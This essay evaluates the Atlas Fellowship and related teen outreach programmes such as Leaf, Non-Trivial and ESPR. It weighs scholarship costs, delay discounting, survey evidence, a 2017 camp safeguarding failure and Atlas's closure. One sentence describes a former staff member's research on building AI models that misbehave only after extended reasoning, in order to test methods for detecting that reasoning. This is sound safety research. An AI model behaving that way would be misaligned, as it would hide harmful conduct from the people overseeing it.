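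So Atlas would pay $4 million for three more exceptional fellows, or about $1.3 million each. If it redirected half of them, which is optimistic, each extra career would cost about $2.7 million, compared with an average of $1.4 million in the earlier cost example. On these assumptions, the extra scholarship money would redirect about half as many careers per dollar as the budget as a whole.

The larger award could be a bargain if the additional applicants it attracts include a disproportionate number of the very best students. If they are mostly people who would apply for anything offering $50,000, Atlas has spent $4 million only to get more applications to review.

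The critic guessed that $25,000 would have attracted 80% to 90% of the same people. If that is right, and the same share held among the fellows, the other $25,000 per fellow, or $2.5 million in total, changed who got 10 to 20 of the places, at a cost of $125,000 to $250,000 each. Without the extra money, those places would have gone to the next people on the list, who were probably almost as good.

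Letting fellows choose how to spend the money makes the scholarships easier to justify. If fellows used each extra dollar half as well as the funder's next-best grantee would have, the true cost of attracting people was $2 million rather than $4 million. This is the best reason to care how fellows spent their scholarships, even if the main purpose was to get them to apply.

### How many apply when there is little money

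Atlas came close to testing all this in 2023, when it cut the award to $10,000 after the collapse of FTX. It still gave scholarships to 99 fellows, so the smaller award was enough to fill the places. It is hard to say whether those fellows were as strong as the previous year's, because Atlas doesn't seem to have published applicant numbers or scores for the two years. Even with those figures, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the smaller award, because by 2023 Atlas had former fellows who could recommend it. One commenter had predicted in 2022 that word of mouth would bring in many more applicants. That is a decent argument for paying a lot in the first year, when a programme has no reputation, and less afterwards.

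Non-Trivial has published more. Its online research course in early 2026 accepted 532 of 3,823 applicants. Their median score on a puzzle test was just below the 99.9th percentile for adults, higher than in any earlier group. Later in the year, 125 students completed its summer fellowship, which awarded $42,000 in scholarships to the winners and $21,000 in project grants. The two programmes together cost about $300,000 to run. Even divided among only the 125 who finished the fellowship, that is $2,400 each, about 3% of the critic's estimate for an Atlas fellow.

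Leaf, which shares an organisation with Non-Trivial, asks parents to pay what they can for its online courses, and about 40% of students in the winter course attended free. The winter 2026 course attracted 3,901 applicants and the summer 2026 course 3,580. Parents contributed $104,000, which more than covered the direct costs of about $76,000, though not the organisation's general running costs.

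These figures don't prove that Atlas overpaid. A take-home puzzle test can't measure agency, and some of the rise in scores could come from undetected help, although Non-Trivial did exclude applicants it caught cheating. We also don't know which students ignored these programmes but would have applied for $50,000. Still, thousands of teenagers, many of them extremely able, now apply to programmes that offer very little money, so the case for the large award depends on the students whom cheaper programmes miss. Nobody has shown that Atlas reached many of them. Students may also need more persuasion to fly to California than to join an online course, but SPARC found that a free trip and time with clever people were already quite persuasive without a $50,000 scholarship.

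## Whether early contact changes careers

A talented teenager can win the scholarship, enjoy eleven days in Berkeley and still have the career they would have had anyway. For Atlas's funder, the programme succeeded only if contact at 16 or 17 changed what some fellows later worked on, and if that change was worth waiting several years for.

### The case for reaching people young

Shlegeris made the fullest case for early contact in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*. He credited several of his points to Claire Zabel, who co-wrote Open Philanthropy's call for proposals the next year, so the essay and the call probably count as one opinion.

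He had noticed that people get harder to recruit to EA as they age, at least once they reach their thirties, and guessed that teenagers might be more open still. He admitted that the trend must stop at some age, and that he didn't know whether a ten-year-old could be recruited. Teenagers also have more free time, especially between school and college, and fewer organisations compete for it. A student who hears about important problems at 17 can take them into account when choosing a degree, and someone who learns good habits of reasoning early has more years to practise them.

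Shlegeris also thought teenagers might have lower standards for who counts as knowledgeable or interesting. That would help recruiters, but it's unclear how it would benefit the teenagers.

His evidence was mostly anecdotal. At a workshop he ran for people fairly new to longtermism, about two-thirds raised their hands when he asked who had heard of EA before turning 18. But newcomers are often young, so a group like this can leave out people who first hear of EA when they are older. By contrast, fewer than 5% of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey, a questionnaire for people in the movement, had heard of EA before 18. Among the most engaged, the median age of first hearing about it was 22.

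Those figures aren't much of an argument against early contact either, since hardly anyone was telling school students about EA. Engagement levels are more informative. They peaked among people who got involved at 20. People who started at 17 were about as engaged as those who started at 22 or 23, and the few who started at 15 or 16 were a little less engaged. The survey therefore gives no sign that starting at 17 is better or much worse than starting at 20. However, it leaves out nearly everyone who became interested in EA at school and left after a year, because people who have left a movement rarely fill in its surveys.

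### What can go wrong before 22

Peter Hurford, who had thought a fair amount about SHIC, worried most that high school students would lose interest during the four years of college ahead of them, before doing any direct work. Ben Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, added that you can talk to college students about next steps, such as taking a particular job, but you have to hope that school students join an EA group later.

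Drift is hard to separate from the openness that made teenagers attractive as recruits. Shlegeris cited survey data implying that people recruited young change their minds more often about which problem matters most. He took this as a good sign, since they would probably end up working on better problems. But a student who gives up climate change for AI safety at 16 may leave for a trading firm at 20. Enthusiasm at the end of a summer programme predicts this no better than enthusiasm in an admissions interview. Atlas had an online community and a project fund that might have kept fellows interested, but it stopped running programmes when even its first fellows were at most a year or two into college.

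Todd also doubted that anyone has much to tell a seventeen-year-old. The usual advice is to go to a prestigious university, pick a quantitative subject that keeps options open, and do internships or interesting projects. Ambitious students mostly hear this already. Advice on which problem to work on could tell them more, because Todd thought some problems were over 100 times better to work on than others in ways that few people know about. But students usually make that choice later.

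When another commenter suggested steering students towards economics, Todd replied that maths and physics were probably better at school, because they leave open a doctorate in economics, whereas economics doesn't leave open one in maths or physics. That's sensible, but a decent maths teacher might give the same advice. He seems to have made an exception for would-be doctors, who rarely hear that one more doctor may make little difference. He also said that four extra years to think about which problem to work on would be pretty useful.

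Hurford also had mixed views. He thought planning a degree around high-impact work was one of the best reasons to hear about EA early, but he wasn't sure what he would have done differently himself. Leaf's experience slightly supports Shlegeris's view. In early 2023 it ran an online course on choosing a degree, and its managing director concluded that the course affected students' choices, although it appealed to fewer applicants than he had expected.

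The argument from practice depends on students not picking up the same habits elsewhere, and on the habits doing them good. Todd thought much of the value came from ideas like actually optimising for your goals, which students can get from smart self-help books. Shlegeris himself worried that some people who get into EA stop doing maths for fun because they feel they ought to be learning about AI safety. If that happens at 16, they may miss the odd intellectual obsessions that would have made them better thinkers. He also feared that the rationality community could leave young people isolated, or less willing to put up with school.

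### The ethics of influencing minors

One ESPR alumnus who attended at 17 thought the camp had greatly increased their expected impact, but still felt uneasy about EA outreach to school students. Teenagers are impressionable, especially around adults they respect, and this alumnus knew others whose experiences had been pretty negative, mostly with the rationality material.

A defender of outreach replied that teenagers will absorb somebody's values anyway, so EA might as well make its case carefully. Critics answered that few teenagers meet such strong and deliberate influence by default, and that EA's values are more "totalizing" than most. The critics seem right about the strength of the influence. Eleven days away from home with impressive adults who have just awarded them $50,000 will affect teenagers more than a talk in the school hall. Parents may reasonably mind if their child comes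 home with new career plans.

A residential programme also has to keep children safe, and ESPR failed at this in 2017. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which helped run the camp, let a man assist there although many CFAR staff had found him manipulative. He invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, and persuaded a staff member to ask the camp director for permission. By the time other staff stepped in, the student had decided not to go.

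The next year, several people publicly accused the man of abusing former partners. CFAR considered the allegations credible and told the ESPR students and their parents about them. CFAR believes he harmed no students, and the student he invited agrees. But CFAR called letting him work at a youth camp an obvious error and admitted it had spent little time vetting volunteers.

ESPR got a new director and moved to a Czech organisation in 2019, and its FAQ now mentions staff trained in first aid and crisis intervention. The failure is still relevant to programmes like Atlas, because staff who know one another socially and pride themselves on questioning ordinary norms may be slow to act when somebody seems creepy. CFAR concluded that it had undervalued procedures that work even when someone is manipulating the people involved. Online programmes avoid some of this risk. Non-Trivial said that nobody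 had reported harm from its early 2026 course, in either its feedback form or an anonymous one.

Atlas responded to the worry about influence by saying it chose instructors who would help fellows clarify and achieve their own values without trying to change what they valued. This is a reasonable answer, because a programme can change someone's career without changing their values. A student who already wants to prevent mass deaths may learn at Atlas that few people work on preventing engineered pandemics, and change their plans for reasons they would fully endorse. Fellows also kept their scholarships whatever they concluded about AI, which removed the most obvious pressure to agree.

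A sixteen-year-old's values are often unsettled, and an instructor who helps clarify them can greatly influence the result. Students could notice which conclusions impressed the instructors.

### What it costs to wait

Shlegeris put a number on the delay. Suppose that work is worth 10% less for every year it comes later. A high school student is on average four years younger than a college student, so recruiting one is worth 0.9⁴, or about 66%, as much. He thought this was tolerable, partly because recruiting high school students might plausibly be 35% cheaper. (Atlas, with its large scholarships, was not the programme to demonstrate this.)

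If the value falls by 30% a year, 24% of it remains after four years (0.7⁴). Recruiting a high school student would then have to cost less than a quarter as much, or succeed more than four times as often, to be the better choice.

Four years is only the difference between two possible recruits. A fellow who was 16 in 2022 might start a research or policy career at 24, eight years after the programme. The table shows the share of the value left after each delay.

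| Delay | 10% a year | 20% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 81% | 64% | 49% |
| 4 years | 66% | 41% | 24% |
| 8 years | 43% | 17% | 6% |

In the earlier cost example, each redirected career cost about $1.4 million. With an eight-year delay, that is like paying $3.3 million for a career that starts today if each year of delay reduces a career's value by 10%, and $24 million if the reduction is 30%.

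People who expect advanced AI soon should use a higher discount rate. Work that starts after very capable systems exist may achieve little, because it may be too late to affect how safely developers build them. If the chance that such systems arrive is a constant *h* each year, the chance that work starting in *t* years will still be in time is (1 − *h*)ᵗ, which is the same formula with *h* as the discount rate. At a 10% rate, there is an even chance that the opportunity disappears within about six and a half years, and at 30%, within about two.

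So 30% is extreme if it depends on AI timelines alone, but there are other reasons to prefer early work. Someone who joins a small field now can train the people who join later, and AI systems may take over some of the research that a 2022 fellow would have done in 2030. The calculation is more favorable for fellows who work on slower-moving problems or start before 24.

### Leaf's comparison with rejected applicants

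The best evidence on whether such programmes change anyone comes from the Changemakers Fellowship, a residential programme that Leaf ran in 2023 and that attracted 755 applicants. Three months afterwards, Leaf and the researcher Michael Noetel compared the students it had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected, adjusting statistically for differences between the groups.

The Start-Up Chile study took much the same approach. The method is especially useful here because seventeen-year-olds often change their plans. If rejected students change theirs as much as admitted students do, the programme probably didn't cause the change.

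Leaf's managing director called the results disappointing. He saw some evidence of positive changes, but less than he would have hoped given the expense. He guessed that the programme was about a third as cost-effective as Leaf's residential the year before, despite more experience and staff time, and he stopped prioritising residential programmes.

This evidence is limited. Leaf didn't assign places at random, and statistical adjustment only accounts for measured differences. Rejected students may have joined other programmes, which would hide part of the effect, and those who answered the survey may have been unusually committed. Three months is also too short to observe a career. Leaf published its conclusion without the effect sizes, so outsiders can't tell a small effect from an uncertain one.

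Leaf had good reason to hope for a better result, and measuring enthusiasm after three months favours one, because four years of college could reduce it. Leaf then ran a much cheaper online history course, whose students reported changes to their university and career plans about as often as the Changemakers fellows did, and a bigger change in their interest in EA. The comparison wasn't controlled, but it gives little support to the idea that a programme must be residential to affect students' plans.

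Atlas was in a good position to run a similar study, since many of its 134 finalists in 2023 must have come close to winning one of the 99 scholarships. It doesn't seem to have published a comparison of finalists and fellows. Even a careful comparison might have missed a useful effect. If 5% of the finalists and 10% of the fellows eventually worked on catastrophic risks, a standard statistical test on groups of that size would detect the difference only about three times in ten.

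### Atlas's own surveys

Atlas surveyed its 2022 fellows anonymously, and more than 80% responded. They rated both their satisfaction with the programme and their likelihood of recommending it at 9 out of 10, at the end and again several months later. The median fellow also reported using certain reasoning techniques about once a week, up from about once a month before Atlas. These included noticing confusion, adjusting confidence levels and finding the crux of a disagreement.

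The high satisfaction scores are almost useless for judging the programme, because clever teenagers who have competed for a place on a free course tend to like it. Leaf's online fellowships in early 2024 also averaged 9.0 for likelihood to recommend, and Leaf's managing director noted that the AI course scored well even though staff had put much less effort into its curriculum. Non-Trivial's 2026 summer fellowship got 9.2.

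The change in reasoning habits is better evidence, since Atlas asked the same question before and after. But Atlas still had no comparison group, and a student who has just learned what a crux is will notice more of them. Using a technique more often may not lead to better decisions either.

Vollmer's impression was that Atlas had been "fairly transformative" for about 30% of fellows, or roughly 33 people. Some had learned mathematics, computing or AI safety faster. Others had made lasting friends, or had for the first time met adults who took their arguments seriously. These are real benefits, but Open Philanthropy can't tell from them how many fellows would work on something different as a result.

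### What former participants are doing in 2026

Leaf now asks students directly how far their career plans have changed. *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* reports that accepted students gave an average answer of 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, up from 4.7 in the previous group. A larger change in their views of the world would make sense, since opinions are much easier to revise than career plans, and 82.5% said their views on the most pressing global problems had shifted.

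Half of these students reported no contact in the previous three months with EA, Non-Trivial or two related sources, and only 6.4% had spent more than ten hours on such material. Leaf was therefore mostly reaching students who were not already committed to these ideas. Some of the newcomers might have found the same ideas at university, in which case Leaf introduced them to the ideas a year or two earlier.

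In 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial also reported what more than 500 recent alumni had gone on to do. The list includes dozens of publications and AI legislation that became state law. More than 40 of the alumni had a named role or fellowship at an EA or AI safety organisation, including MATS, Redwood Research and several university groups.

If those 40 were all among the 500, they would make up about 8%, which is more than the one in twenty in the earlier cost example. But this isn't a fair conversion rate, because the two organisations have taught many more students than they have tracked, and successful alumni are easier to find. Running a university group or spending three months on a fellowship is also a much smaller commitment than a career. Leaf selects partly for altruism, so some of these students were probably already heading towards this work, and without a comparison group nobody can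 say how many.

Older estimates for SPARC and ESPR varied even more. In the discussion of Shlegeris's essay, one commenter couldn't think of anyone in Britain or the EU who had attended these programmes and now worked full-time on EA, and suggested a rate below 1%. Another, who had looked at similar programmes, was excited about the careers of one in three participants, but admitted to having an incentive to be optimistic and not knowing how much of this the programmes had caused. The two commenters were counting different things, and ESPR's first students had attended only four years before the discussion.

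### Atlas's fellows and staff

Atlas doesn't appear to have published a survey of its fellows' careers, so the evidence is individual stories. The best documented is that of Jason Hausenloy, a 2022 fellow from Singapore. In a testimonial for Atlas, he said that the fellowship's ambition and its material on artificial general intelligence had inspired him to help develop a proposal for an international AI verification agency. The proposal was part of a report for the UN's disaster risk office. He later became a visiting fellow at the United Nations University, where he studied AI governance. In 2024 the Foresight Institute still described him as a high school student, one who had interned with the Singapore government and two AI safety organisations.

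This is what Atlas's funder hoped for, and it took about two years rather than eight. But this sort of case is also the hardest to credit to a programme, since Hausenloy had also won an Emergent Ventures grant and ran Singapore's National Economics Olympiad. He says Atlas inspired the proposal, and there's no reason to doubt him, but someone with his record might well have found AI governance another way in 2023, when the subject was widely covered in the news.

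The staff are easier to trace. Sydney Von Arx went to METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems. She worked there on adversarial stress-testing and has since left, according to METR's *Sydney Von Arx*. In 2026 she was a mentor at MATS and, according to MATS's *Sydney Von Arx*, had joined an organisation called Nightingale. Her project was to build AI models that misbehave only after substantial reasoning, then find out which methods can detect that reasoning without triggering the misbehaviour. Aric Floyd, an Atlas instructor, joined METR's operations staff, according to METR's *Aric Floyd*.

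Vollmer became chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, though its current team page no longer lists him. Nicole Sanna, who built and managed Atlas's operations systems, is now its chief of staff. These moves mean that Vollmer was serious when he explained why the programme was closing. They are not evidence about early contact, since the founders already cared about AI risk when they started Atlas.

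### Why Atlas closed

In November 2023, Vollmer wrote to tell fellows, parents and supporters that Atlas would run no more programmes. He gave three reasons. Funding for programmes like Atlas had changed and was unlikely to support the growth he had hoped for. Atlas had helped exceptional young people pursue ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". Because AI was advancing quickly, he and other staff expected to do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

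The funding reason explains why Atlas couldn't grow, but not why it couldn't continue with 100 students a year. Open Philanthropy had made its last grant only that April. Money for teenage programmes was also still available. Carina Initiatives now funds ESPR and has made a multi-year commitment to Non-Trivial and Leaf.

Vollmer's admission about results carries some weight because founders rarely volunteer one in a farewell letter. He said it followed a thorough evaluation of the programme's effects, but he didn't give the findings or say what he had hoped for, so Atlas may have fallen slightly short of a very high target or well short of a reasonable one.

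His point about AI safety is the same discount calculation, applied to the staff's own careers. An experienced organiser could start useful work within months, while most fellows would need years. This difference mattered more the sooner staff expected advanced AI. Staff could believe this and still think Atlas had been worth running in 2022.

Impala reports that Atlas was still paying out about $688,000 in scholarships in 2024 and made a $10,000 grant that year to a Swiss nonprofit to support the safe advancement of science and technology.
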